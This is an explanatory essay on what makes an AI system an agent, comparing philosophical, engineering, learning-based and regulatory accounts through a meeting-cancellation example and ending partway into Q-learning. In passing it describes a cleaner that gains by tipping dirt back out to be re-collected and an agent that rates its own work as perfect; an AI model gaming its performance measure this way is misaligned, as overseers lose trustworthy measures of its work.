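# Agency in AI systems: deciding, acting on an environment, and the comparison with human agency

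## What is asked when an AI system is called an agent

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing or causing events. In artificial intelligence, "agent" is an engineering term for a system that takes in information, selects an output and changes its surroundings through an effector, such as a motor or a software call. Philosophers of action usually require more of an agent, such as acting for reasons, acting from an intention or having goals of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry notes that, in a very broad sense, agency is virtually everywhere, because anything that changes something else can count as acting on it. In May 2026 the philosopher Daniel Weinstock opened a symposium by asking whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by the word. According to the symposium report, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal,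 2026), participants still disagreed about the nature of agency in the last session.

Suppose two managers each want to cancel a Thursday meeting. One asks an assistant, Ruth, who opens the calendar, finds the five people invited, and emails them a two-line apology. The other types the same request to a language-model agent, which consists of a language model (a network that has learned to predict text) and ordinary software, called the runtime, that lets the model use tools. The runtime passes the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs text that the runtime treats as a call to the calendar. The runtime makes the call and adds the list of invitees to the model's input. The model then outputs a message and five addresses, and the runtime sends the email. Both meetings are cancelled, and none of the ten recipients could tell from the wording whether a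 person or an AI system had sent the email. What, if anything, did Ruth do that the system did not?

One possible answer is that Ruth knew why she was writing. She could also have objected that the meeting mattered, and she would have been embarrassed to cancel the wrong one. Another is that the system had its goal only because somebody typed it in, though similarly, Ruth would have left the meeting alone if nobody had asked. A third possible answer is "nothing", or nothing that bears on whether an action took place.

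People easily confuse this question with questions about consciousness, intelligence and legal agency. Consciousness means having experiences. Some philosophers make it a condition of agency, but the AI researcher Tegan Maharaj told the symposium that the forms of agency that matter for safety and governance often do not require it. Intelligence is how well a system solves problems. The Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for a lecture by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, describes AI as successful agency without intelligence, while Xabier Barandiaran, a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country, suggested the reverse at the symposium, that AI is intelligence without agency. Legal agency is a status under which one party's acts bind another, as when a broker signs for a client. Lawyers can consider who is responsible for an AI system without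 settling the philosophical disputes. For example, *How to Count AIs* (2026), on liability for AI agents, identifies them as things that behave as if they were rationally pursuing goals, whether or not they are conscious.

### Doing something and having it happen

Ruth raises her hand to greet a colleague, and later her leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee. The greeting is something she did, whereas the kick happened to her. Wong (2025) uses similar contrasts in *Interrogating artificial agency*, including the case of a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and points out that the same distinction applies to thinking. A person can reason through a problem to its solution, or the solution can simply occur to them while their mind wanders.

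Ludwig Wittgenstein put the puzzle as a subtraction: take the fact that my arm goes up away from the fact that I raise it, and what remains? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry adds the case of a sleeper whose arm goes up because someone tickles her. The movement may be the same as in a greeting, so whatever remains after the subtraction has to lie somewhere else. (Some philosophers deny that there is a separable remainder to find.)

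Behaviour can have an internal cause without being an action. Ruth's reflex kick at the doctor's comes from her own nerves and muscles, but it is not something she does. Behaviour can also have a purpose without being the work of an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, observes that a heart can beat well or badly, judged by what hearts are for, yet is not an agent. A glacier grinding down a valley does not even have a purpose to be judged by.

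Either email could also go out by accident. Ruth's sleeve might brush the trackpad while she has a draft open, or a server fault might release an old message from the queue with no output from the model. Wong similarly distinguishes a machine output that results from learning from one that results from a glitch in the circuit, but warns that our ability to tell the two apart does not show that the machine is active, in any substantial way, when there is no glitch. A thermostat may turn on the heating because the room is cold or because a wire has shorted, but few people would conclude that in the cold room it does something in the sense that Ruth does when she sends an email. The glitch cases separate normal working from malfunction, a distinction that applies to anything with a function, including a heart.

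### Whether the system can act at all

Wong therefore separates two problems. The *problem of action* is to determine when a system's behaviour is an exercise of its agency and when it is something that happens to it. The *problem of agenthood* is to determine whether the system can act at all. Anyone who sorts a system's behaviour into actions and happenings has already assumed that the system can act.

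Philosophers mostly made that assumption without noticing, because they began with healthy adult humans, and hardly anyone doubts that such people can act. The question that interested them was how Ruth's greeting differs from her kick. Wong reports that the prevailing view also used to be that action requires reason and reason requires language, which excluded animals. This criterion has become awkward now that language models produce fluent text, although on the old view language was only necessary for reason, not sufficient.

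Harry Frankfurt was an early exception. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a teaching page, reconstructs the argument he made in 1978. Spiders, like people, are sometimes active and sometimes passive with respect to the movements of their bodies, and the contrast is the same in both. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore it cannot explain it in people either. This argument depends on the claim that the contrast is the same. A philosopher who thinks that human action is a special kind that requires intention can agree that spiders do things but deny that they do them as Ruth does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position, on which intentional agency is one kind among several. But if Frankfurt is right, a lack of intentions would not by itself rule out the email system as an agent.

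Agenthood was already a practical question about infants and animals before it was one about AI, as when we ask when a baby begins to act. Wong thinks that in such doubtful cases the question of agenthood has to come first, but that nobody can settle it without some idea of what acting would look like for the creature concerned.

Wong thinks AI researchers have also skipped the problem, but for a different reason. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook starts from the premise that AI systems are agents, without defending it. An engineer could fairly reply that "agent" is a technical term and that a definition needs no defence. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics in software engineering, likewise separates the technical label "agentic AI" from the philosophical notion of agency. Wong's complaint is strong when someone confuses the technical sense with the ordinary one,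 and reasons that because an email system is an agent, it must have decided to cancel the meeting.

### Looking inside and watching from outside

Wong identifies two ways of investigating whether a system can act. In what he calls the architectural approach, researchers study the internal organisation of clear cases of agents and look for the same organisation in other systems. They differ a good deal over what to look for. Many philosophers look for a capacity to act on reasons, physiologists look for central control of movement as opposed to local reflexes, and some theorists look for a living or lifelike system that keeps itself going.

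Researchers who take the behavioural approach study an AI system as field biologists might study a new species they cannot dissect. They watch it, perhaps interact with it, and ask whether it behaves like an agent, or whether they could make sense of it without treating it as one. Alan Turing's 1950 test is an example of this approach. A machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Turing meant this as a test for thinking, but Wong extends it to agency, arguing that thinking is itself something one does.

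People who define agency by how human beings work internally risk excluding anything built differently, which Wong calls chauvinism. A language model has no limbs, and nothing in it corresponds neatly to a central nervous system that controls peripheral reflexes, but these differences don't count against its agency unless someone explains why a different design could not support agency. Behavioural tests can also be too narrow. Turing's test measures likeness to a person, so a spider would fail it.

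The more familiar danger of judging by behaviour is attributing too much agency. The classic evidence comes from Heider and Simmel (1944), who describe in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* a stop-motion film they made, about two and a half minutes long. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduates and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 wrote about living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen students reported a connected story. In a typical one, a man is waiting for a girl, she arrives with another man, and the men fight.

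In a further experiment, 36 students were told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. This is poor evidence of a spontaneous tendency to see shapes as people, because the questionnaire asked what kind of person the triangle was. The earlier result, 33 out of 34, is better evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone believed the cardboard shapes wanted anything, because people describe cartoons this way without believing it. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight", explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. The film also had agents behind it, since the two psychologists had a sequence of scenes in mind. The viewers noticed purposeful patterns that were really there, and their mistake, if they made one, was to attribute the purposes to the shapes instead of the psychologists.

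The same could be true of language models, which learn from text that people wrote for reasons of their own. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind, a rule of thumb that worked when almost all such language came from humans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likens the effect to seeing faces in ambiguous shapes. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argued at the May symposium that language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data, that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that resembling agents does not make them agents. The psychology is a reason to discount first impressions, but it does not by itself establish her conclusion. Ruth's colleagues rely on much the same tendency to see a mind behind language when they take her email as something she did, and they are right.

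So Wong wants both kinds of evidence. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) gives an example of why observing behaviour may not be enough. A robot vacuum cleaner and a speck of dust in a draught may trace similar paths across a room, but only the vacuum cleaner uses outside information and its own resources to complete a task. Wong goes further, holding that if a system passed strict behavioural tests and investigators then found nothing inside it that could plausibly ground the attribution, they would withdraw it.

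This seems right for crude cases. Suppose the cancellation email came from a script that sends the same two lines whenever a message contains the word "cancel". Nobody who knew this would still consider the script an agent. But one more request, such as "cancel unless the auditors have already booked their train", would have revealed the script's limits through its behaviour. The case therefore does not show that a system's internal workings matter beyond the behaviour they produce.

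Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, think that both searches are misdirected. They see agency as a status that emerges from social interaction and can vary with the observer and the legal setting, rather than a property that could be found in a system. They also see a motive for calling a model an agent, since a company that persuades the public to see its model that way can let the model take the blame. This warning holds whatever agency turns out to be. Their claim that agency is a social status is harder to accept in full, because people who disagree about the email system point to facts about it, such as what it would have done if the request had been different. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, advised the symposium to drop the question of whether AI systems are "really" agents and ask which capacities they have and which of those matter for the purpose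 at hand, questions that have to be answered for particular systems.

### Five systems

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on below a set point and off above it. The heating warms the room, so the thermostat's output affects its later input. The thermostat does not learn this behavior, because its maker fixed the link between cold and heating.

An *image classifier* assigns pictures to categories. AlexNet, from 2012, takes in one picture and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. In training, as Butlin describes it, the network produces its probabilities for a picture and then receives the correct label. Over many pictures, a procedure makes small adjustments to the network's internal weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. AlexNet's outputs do not affect which picture comes next. Chai and Railton note that people do not typically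 count such systems as agents, because they take no actions other than predicting and categorising.

The *game player* is DQN, which reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. It learned through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system uses numerical rewards to learn which outputs bring the most reward over a whole sequence. DQN takes in the pixels on the screen and puts out joystick moves, and each move affects the screen it receives next. Nobody supplies the correct move, and the only reward is the change in the score. This reward can mislead, since a move that scores nothing now may be the only way to score heavily later. DQN is also very narrow, because it trained on each game separately and lost the ability to play one when it trained on another.

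The system that sent the email is a *language-model agent*. Programmers have argued over the term, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines as a language model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve goals. In a 2024 guide for developers, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguished "agents", in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools, from "workflows", in which a programmer has set the steps in advance. An email system is a workflow if its code always opens the calendar, fills in a template and sends it, even if a language model is involved. In the case of the two managers, the system is an agent because the model's output determines whether to consult the calendar and what to do if it lists two meetings on Thursday.

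The *person* is Ruth. She is the only one of the five whose agency nobody seriously doubts, so most theories start from someone like her. She may have typed the apology out of habit, while thinking about lunch. She still cancelled the meeting, and a theory too strict to count that as an action would exclude the clear case of agency along with the doubtful ones.

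## The engineering account: sensing, deciding and acting

An engineer can describe both a thermostat and Ruth as agents. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They explain that a person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands, legs and a vocal tract for actuators. A robot may have cameras and motors. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen. By this definition, both Ruth and the email system acted when she cancelled the meeting.

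### A function from percepts to actions

A *percept* is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and the *percept sequence* is everything they have delivered so far. The *agent function* pairs every possible percept sequence with an action. In *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the textbook, Roli writes this as f : P∗ → A, where P∗ is the set of possible percept sequences and A is the set of available actions.

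Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Under one simple agent function, the cleaner sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A table of this function needs a row for each possible sequence of percepts. There are 4 sequences of one percept, 16 of two and 64 of three, and a table covering the first ten steps has 1,398,100 rows. A one-line program can produce every row, because the action depends only on the latest percept.

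The agent function is an abstract description of what a system does in every case, and the *agent program* is the code that produces this behavior. Two cleaners can run different programs and have the same agent function. In principle, an observer could recover the function without opening the machine by trying every input sequence and recording the response. If the machine behaves partly at random, the observer would have to try each sequence many times.

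Russell and Norvig judge an agent function by its consequences, using a *performance measure* that scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. The measure doesn't rely on the agent's own assessment, because an agent that scored itself could get full marks by wrongly rating its work as perfect. Choosing a good measure is difficult. If the designer counts the dirt picked up in a shift, the cleaner's best strategy is to repeatedly clean the floor and tip the dirt back out. Awarding one point for each clean square at each step avoids this.

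In this vocabulary, a *rational* agent selects the action with the highest expected score, given what it has sensed and any knowledge its designer built in. A rational action can still turn out badly. For example, a pedestrian who crosses an empty street is acting rationally even if a door falls off a passing airliner and hits her.

Whether an agent is rational depends on how its performance is scored as much as on how it is built. Russell and Norvig hold that no other agent can expect to beat the simple cleaner if clean squares stay clean and the designer awards one point per clean square at each step over 1,000 steps. If the designer also deducts a point for every move, the same cleaner does badly because it keeps moving between two squares that are already clean.

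They also use "autonomy" in an unusual sense, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own percepts. Their example is a wasp that drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times if the caterpillar keeps being moved. In this sense a thermostat has no autonomy, even if it runs for years without anyone touching it.

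The five systems compare as follows.

| System | Percepts | Actuators | A plausible performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Heating switch | Time spent near the set temperature |
| AlexNet | One picture | Display of 1,000 probabilities | Share of pictures labelled correctly |
| DQN | Pixels on the screen | Joystick moves | Game score |
| Email system | Request, calendar entries, results of tool calls | Calls to calendar and email software | Right people told, and nobody else |
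| Ruth | What she sees, hears and reads | Hands and voice | Nobody has fixed one |

The last cell describes a real difference. Ruth's manager could score her by how many invitees she reaches, but she could answer that she was trying to do something else.

### Purpose as feedback

Researchers hoped to describe machines and living things in one vocabulary before AI existed as a field. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies the object. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

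Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to make the word "purpose" acceptable in science again. They did not think that every machine has a purpose. People use clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement does not tend towards any final state, and a gun works just as well when fired at random. By contrast, a target-seeking torpedo steers to reduce its error, using signals from the target that show how far off course it is. This is *negative feedback*, and they proposed to call behaviour teleological, or goal-directed, when negative feedback controls it. They classed a snake's strike as purposeful but not teleological, because it is too quick to be corrected on the way. They ranked goal-directed behaviour that involves prediction, such as a cat running to where a mouse is going to be, above behaviour that does not, such as an amoeba following a source.

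A machine that overcorrects swings further and further to either side of its target. When patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water to drink, their hand moves in a very similar way, swinging more widely as it nears the mouth. Because of this similarity, the three suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

Like the 1943 account, Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent depends on inputs and outputs and not on what the object is made of, but it does not require feedback. AlexNet can therefore be an agent under their definition, though it would not count as goal-directed under the 1943 test because its labels never come back to it as input. Russell and Norvig also locate purpose in a performance measure, which usually belongs to a designer, whereas the torpedo's goal shows in how it corrects itself. Nothing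 in their agent has to register how well it is doing.

### From a prediction to a decision

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) has separate headings for prediction, decision and action. A spam filter illustrates why distinguishing them is useful.

Suppose a spam filter gives a message a probability of 0.8 of being spam. Discarding a good message counts as a loss of 10, and delivering a spam message counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if the filter discards the message and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if it delivers it. To minimize expected loss, the filter delivers the message, even though the message is probably spam.

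In general, for a probability p, discarding has the lower expected loss only if 10(1 − p) is less than p, which means p must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the decision always matches the label, which may be why people so easily confuse one with the other.

Adding an option can change the decision even if the prediction stays the same. Suppose the engineer adds a junk folder, and putting a message there incurs a loss of 2 if it is good, because the recipient finds it late, and 0.3 if it is spam. The expected loss is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64, which is lower than for either of the other options. This comparison assumes that the 0.8 is accurate, meaning that about eight in ten such messages are spam.

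The filter could be implemented by two different programs. An engineer who knows the original error penalties can work out the threshold in advance and write a program that discards any message scoring above 10/11, without comparing penalties itself. Another program could calculate and compare the expected penalties afresh for each message. Both programs have the same agent function, so on the engineering account either both decide or neither does. Anyone who thinks that deciding means weighing one option against another will want to distinguish them, and will have to look at the code to do so.

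The filter starts with a category and then needs a rule for acting on it. In *optimisation*, the designer starts with the possible actions and has the system compare their expected results. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o | a, e) × U(o)

Here P(o | a, e) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a, given the evidence e, and U(o) is a number for how good that outcome is. The system selects the action with the highest total. The spam rule is a simple case of this, with costs as negative utilities. In larger cases, the utilities also have to determine the trade-offs between goals that can conflict, such as safety, speed, comfort, obeying the law and profit for Russell and Norvig's automated taxi.

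Many actions also change the situation in which the next choice arises. Engineers model this as a loop: the environment is in a state, the agent selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and a next state, from which the agent selects again. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, give the standard equation for choosing well in such a loop, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In slightly simpler notation it is:

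V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + β V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the state that follows. The discount factor β, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the next state is uncertain, V(s′) is replaced by the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

A robot cleaner with very little charge left can either suck up the crumb beneath it for 1 point, which drains the battery, or drive to the next square for no points and then clean up a spill worth 5. If β, the discount applied to later rewards, is 0.9, driving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot drives. If β is 0.1, driving is worth only 0.5, so the robot takes the crumb. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for DQN, estimates such values from experience.

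Benthall and Clark warn that satisfying a Bellman equation is a less precise test of agency than it looks, because there are many trivial ways to do it. For example, one can assign a reward of 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else. Any system then maximises its reward perfectly, even a paving stone lying still. The test can rule systems out only if someone sets the reward without first looking at their behaviour.

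### How an output reaches the world

A computer needs other hardware to turn a number in its memory into a physical effect. A thermostat compares temperatures and, if the room is too cold, closes a switch that opens a gas valve, and the boiler lights. In a robot, the program outputs a number, a circuit turns it into a current, the motor turns the wheel, and a sensor on the axle measures how far the wheel turned.

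Software can reach just as far without moving parts. A program that fills in and submits an airline's web form causes the airline's server to record a booking, which leaves one fewer seat on sale. If a program's output is itself code, another program can run it and delete a file. In a language-model agent, the runtime is the program that acts on the model's text. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of research on agents, quote a description of the "softbot", or software robot, whose effectors are commands that change something, such as moving or compressing a file, and whose sensors are commands that only return information, such as listing a directory.

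Russell and Norvig argue that an environment's complexity matters more than whether it is physical, in reply to the objection that a screenful of text is not a real environment. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in a physical environment, but the light never changes and the robot can only accept or reject each part. A program that gathers news for its users on the internet has to cope with failed connections, new sources and other people's software.

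A person often turns an AI system's output into physical action. For example, a classifier marks a part as faulty on a screen, and a worker takes the part off the belt. Russell and Norvig count displaying something on a screen as acting, so by their definition the classifier is still an agent. If the factory later connects the same output to a mechanical arm, the system has considerably more power over its surroundings, even though its weights have not changed.

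### The same picture in official definitions

Lawmakers and standards bodies describe AI in much the same terms. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" rather than an agent. Such a system infers from its input how to generate outputs, including predictions and decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

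*EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the Commission's guidelines take the definition's reference to environments to mean that AI systems are active, not passive, with a robotic arm as an example. *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, by the law firm CMS, covers the guidelines' exclusion of simple rule-based systems. An ordinary thermostat presumably falls outside the Act for that reason, since it infers nothing, even though it influences a physical environment.

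ISO/IEC define an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions "to achieve its goals". The entry for an AI system mentions "human-defined objectives", so the agent's goals are probably also set by people. The introduction adds that words such as "decisions" and "knowledge" are not meant to anthropomorphise. A corrected version of December 2025 keeps the definition of an agent, as does a draft amendment (ISO/IEC, 2025) that adds terms such as "large language model" and "prompt".

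The OECD compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its post about that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work on a complex objective over a longer period. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds technical errors in many official definitions and assembles a new one from the documentation of six AI developers. This definition adds planning and multi-step action, but it also starts with a system that perceives and acts.

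None of these definitions requires a system to have beliefs, intentions or experiences. If regulators had to establish that a system has a mind before applying the rules, they could never apply them.

### What speaks for the account

The account's main strength is its breadth. A designer can use the same four headings (performance measure, environment, actuators, sensors) to describe a taxi, a web program or a spider, and can compare systems that have little else in common. If one cleaning machine follows a list of rules and another runs a neural network, the designer can compare them by running both on the same floor and counting the clean squares. People can agree on the count even if they disagree about whether either machine wants a clean floor.

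The headings also help locate failures. Suppose the apology for the Thursday meeting goes to the wrong five people. The calendar may have been out of date, which is a fault in sensing. The system may have picked the wrong one of two meetings, which is a fault in selection. Or the mail server may have released an old draft, which is a fault in the actuator. A manager could ask the same questions about Ruth's email without having any view on what an intention is.

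Nobody can test a language model on every percept sequence, and a good performance measure is much harder to write for an assistant than for floor cleaning. But someone who makes beliefs or intentions a condition of agency faces both difficulties and also has to say what would count as evidence of a belief.

### The thermostat objection

An account this broad counts a great many things as agents. Roli includes thermostats along with humans and robots. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program senses and acts, and "agent" no longer distinguishes one program from another.

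Wooldridge and Jennings had already described a narrower usage. Agents in their "weak" sense are computer systems with four properties: they work without direct human intervention, communicate with other agents, respond in time to changes around them, and take the initiative in pursuit of goals. (In a "stronger" sense, researchers also describe or build the system in terms of knowledge, belief and intention.) A thermostat meets the first and third conditions, but it doesn't communicate with other agents or take the initiative. The communication requirement makes sense for the networked software that Wooldridge and Jennings were surveying, but as a condition on agency in general it wrongly excludes animals such as solitary spiders, which have no agent-communication language.

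The email system reads the calendar, writes to people and works without help, but it shows less initiative because it does nothing until a manager types a request. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, builds a theory around this limit. A personal assistant might receive a warning from work, a burst of family messages and a health alert within a few minutes, and the signals alone don't determine which matters most or whether to interrupt at all. Ferreira argues that feedback explains how a system approaches a target it already has, but not which target it should take up or when it should do nothing. The textbook's formalism can represent doing nothing, since that is one of the vacuum cleaner's options and can fill any row of the table, but it doesn't specify which rows should contain it. Ferreira proposes a framework but reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether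 assistants built on it would make better judgments.

Franklin and Graesser proposed a different test. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and thereby affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect what it reads next, and because it stops after one run until somebody calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, although one that corrects words as the user types might pass. AlexNet also fails, but DQN passes while it is playing. The email system probably passes, because each call to the calendar changes what the model receives next, and because Franklin and Graesser allow an agent's "own" agenda to consist of goals that another agent built into it.

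They concede that a thermostat also counts as an agent, since it is part of the room and acts over time on the air it measures. They also accept that agency depends on surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark. A robot in a dark room has lost an opportunity to act, but it is odd to say that it has lost the capacity and regains it when the lights come on.

Russell and Norvig reply that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not an absolute division between agents and everything else. Franklin and Graesser note that the 1995 edition of their textbook already took this position. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. I2AI's *Environments & Agents*, a set of course notes, quotes the same passage from a 2022 printing.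 Russell and Norvig see AI as dealing with artefacts that have considerable computing power and face non-trivial decisions.

The reply works well against anyone who says the definition is false. It does less to exclude the thermostat, because analysing a thermostat as an agent is useful. A heating engineer who thinks in terms of a sensor, a set point and an actuator can explain why a thermostat above a radiator leaves the rest of the room cold. More importantly, anyone who gives this reply gives up any claim to explain what Ruth has that the email system lacks. If "this is an agent" only means "it is useful to analyse this as an agent", then the email system easily qualifies, and it is still an open question whether it cancelled the meeting in the sense that Ruth did.

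### Whether the framework misleads

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that the concept of an agent holds AI research back. Definitions of "agent" vary between research groups, and some are so broad that they may cover even soap bubbles. Properties such as autonomy and intention are also hard to measure. Gardner and Baulin argue that language models transform large arrays of numbers, and that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics. Such words can also lead researchers to try to engineer vaguely defined mental states. They would reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. They want more research on the dynamics of whole systems, models of the world, and computation in physical materials.

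Much of this counts more against the stronger usage that Wooldridge and Jennings described, in which engineers speak of beliefs and intentions, than against the textbook scheme, because an agent function contains no beliefs. A higher-level description is also not misleading just because a lower-level one exists. The arrays of numbers are themselves a convenient way of describing voltages in a chip, and few engineers would stop using them for that reason.

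Benthall and Clark make a more modest complaint that is easier to accept. Companies now often divide a job among several calls to a language model and label the result a multi-agent system. They argue that this is in some respects ordinary software design, like breaking a program into subroutines, and does not by itself add any goals or responsibility. Someone who hears "a team of agents" may well assume that it does.

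Gardner and Baulin also mapped the research literature and found a persistent gap between critical discussion of agents and practical work on them. This is evidence about what researchers write and cite, but showing that the framework produces worse systems would require comparing projects that used it with projects that did not. Their closest evidence is a comparison between active inference, which gives a system explicit "beliefs" and "preferences", and reinforcement learning, which can take less computation to run because it does without them. But reinforcement learning also uses an agent, which observes a state, selects an action and receives a reward. The comparison therefore favours a simpler idea of an agent over a more complex one, and gives no reason to abandon the idea.

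## The learning account: exploiting the effects of one's own outputs

On the engineering account, a thermostat qualifies as an agent because any link between a sensor and an actuator will do, no matter how the link came about. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that its origin was what mattered. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that a system can only come to behave in this way by learning. Butlin, who starts from Dretske's theory and then amends it, states it as three conditions. An output is an action if an internal state causes it through a link that arose as follows:

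1. The internal state correlates with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of that type when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

Suppose a bird has never encountered red pellets, but its visual system enters a certain state whenever one is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a red pellet, eats it and finds that it tastes good. After some repetition, the state reliably leads to pecking. The third condition holds because the habit would not have formed if the state had occurred just as often in front of gravel. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets. He was even willing to say that the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it, and that this belief helps explain why it pecks.

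Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat that turns on the heater below 68 degrees Fahrenheit to explain what learning contributes. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause* of the heater coming on. The *structuring cause* is whatever arranged things so that a fall in temperature turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. For the thermostat, that is the person who wired it, whereas for the bird it is its own past success with red pellets.

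Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or a designer could not set up the link just as well. One reply is that thermostats would then be agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this unsatisfying because it only shows that the learning requirement gives the expected answers. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, offers a reason for the requirement. An agent must control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour has to be its own, and Räz argues that a mechanism becomes a system's own through learning. His example is a game in which an attacker shows an arrow before each move to the left or right, and a defender has to move the same way to block it. The defending program starts with no information about what the arrows mean. Rewards for successful blocks change its internal probabilities until it follows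 the arrows, and control gradually passes from the designer to the program.

On the learning account, a spider building its web purely by instinct would not be acting. But it is hard to see why such a spider would be any less active than a bird that had learned to find food.

### A classifier with no goal

AlexNet, the image classifier, meets all three of Dretske's conditions. After training, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas. That pattern leads the network to give "panda" a high probability, and training preserved the weights that produce this effect because the pattern occurs when the picture contains a panda. But Butlin objects that AlexNet pursues no goal and only performs a function, as a heart does, which is not enough to make it an agent.

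AlexNet and DQN, the Atari player, learn in ways that differ in a relevant respect. Without that difference, the objection would be only a clash of intuitions, because someone could accept that AlexNet is an agent, as Russell and Norvig's definition already implies.

AlexNet trains by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback is the correct answer. The labels it outputs never affect which picture comes next, so its performance depends only on how good each answer is, and it cannot gain by giving one answer to improve a later one.

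DQN learns only from its score, and its moves affect which screens appear later, so to play well it must learn which moves lead to good positions. Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode, for example by making later rewards possible.

He proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

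- At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and they do so because of a process that involved learning.
- This process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about which inputs follow which outputs influences the process, and its function is to promote a specific form of feedback, such as a score, over episodes of interaction.

A system can have either learning or instrumental behaviour without the other. AlexNet learns, but it does not learn instrumental behaviour. If a programmer gives a robot an efficient route through a maze, each of the robot's steps serves a later one, but the robot did not learn to behave this way. Butlin counts neither system as an agent. Räz's defender would also not qualify if its blocks had no effect on which arrow came next, even though it learned what the arrows meant.

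Ruth easily qualifies as an agent on the learning account. She opened the calendar to find out whom to write to, and she had learned from long experience to do that first. She would still qualify even if she typed the apology out of habit while thinking about lunch, because a learned habit also counts.

### How a later reward changes an earlier move

DQN learns by a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it makes move a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, the system calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

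R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the move with the highest estimated value in that state. The error is the difference between the system's earlier estimate of the move's value and its new estimate after observing the reward and the new state. The system corrects Q(s, a) by a fraction of this error, set by the learning rate.

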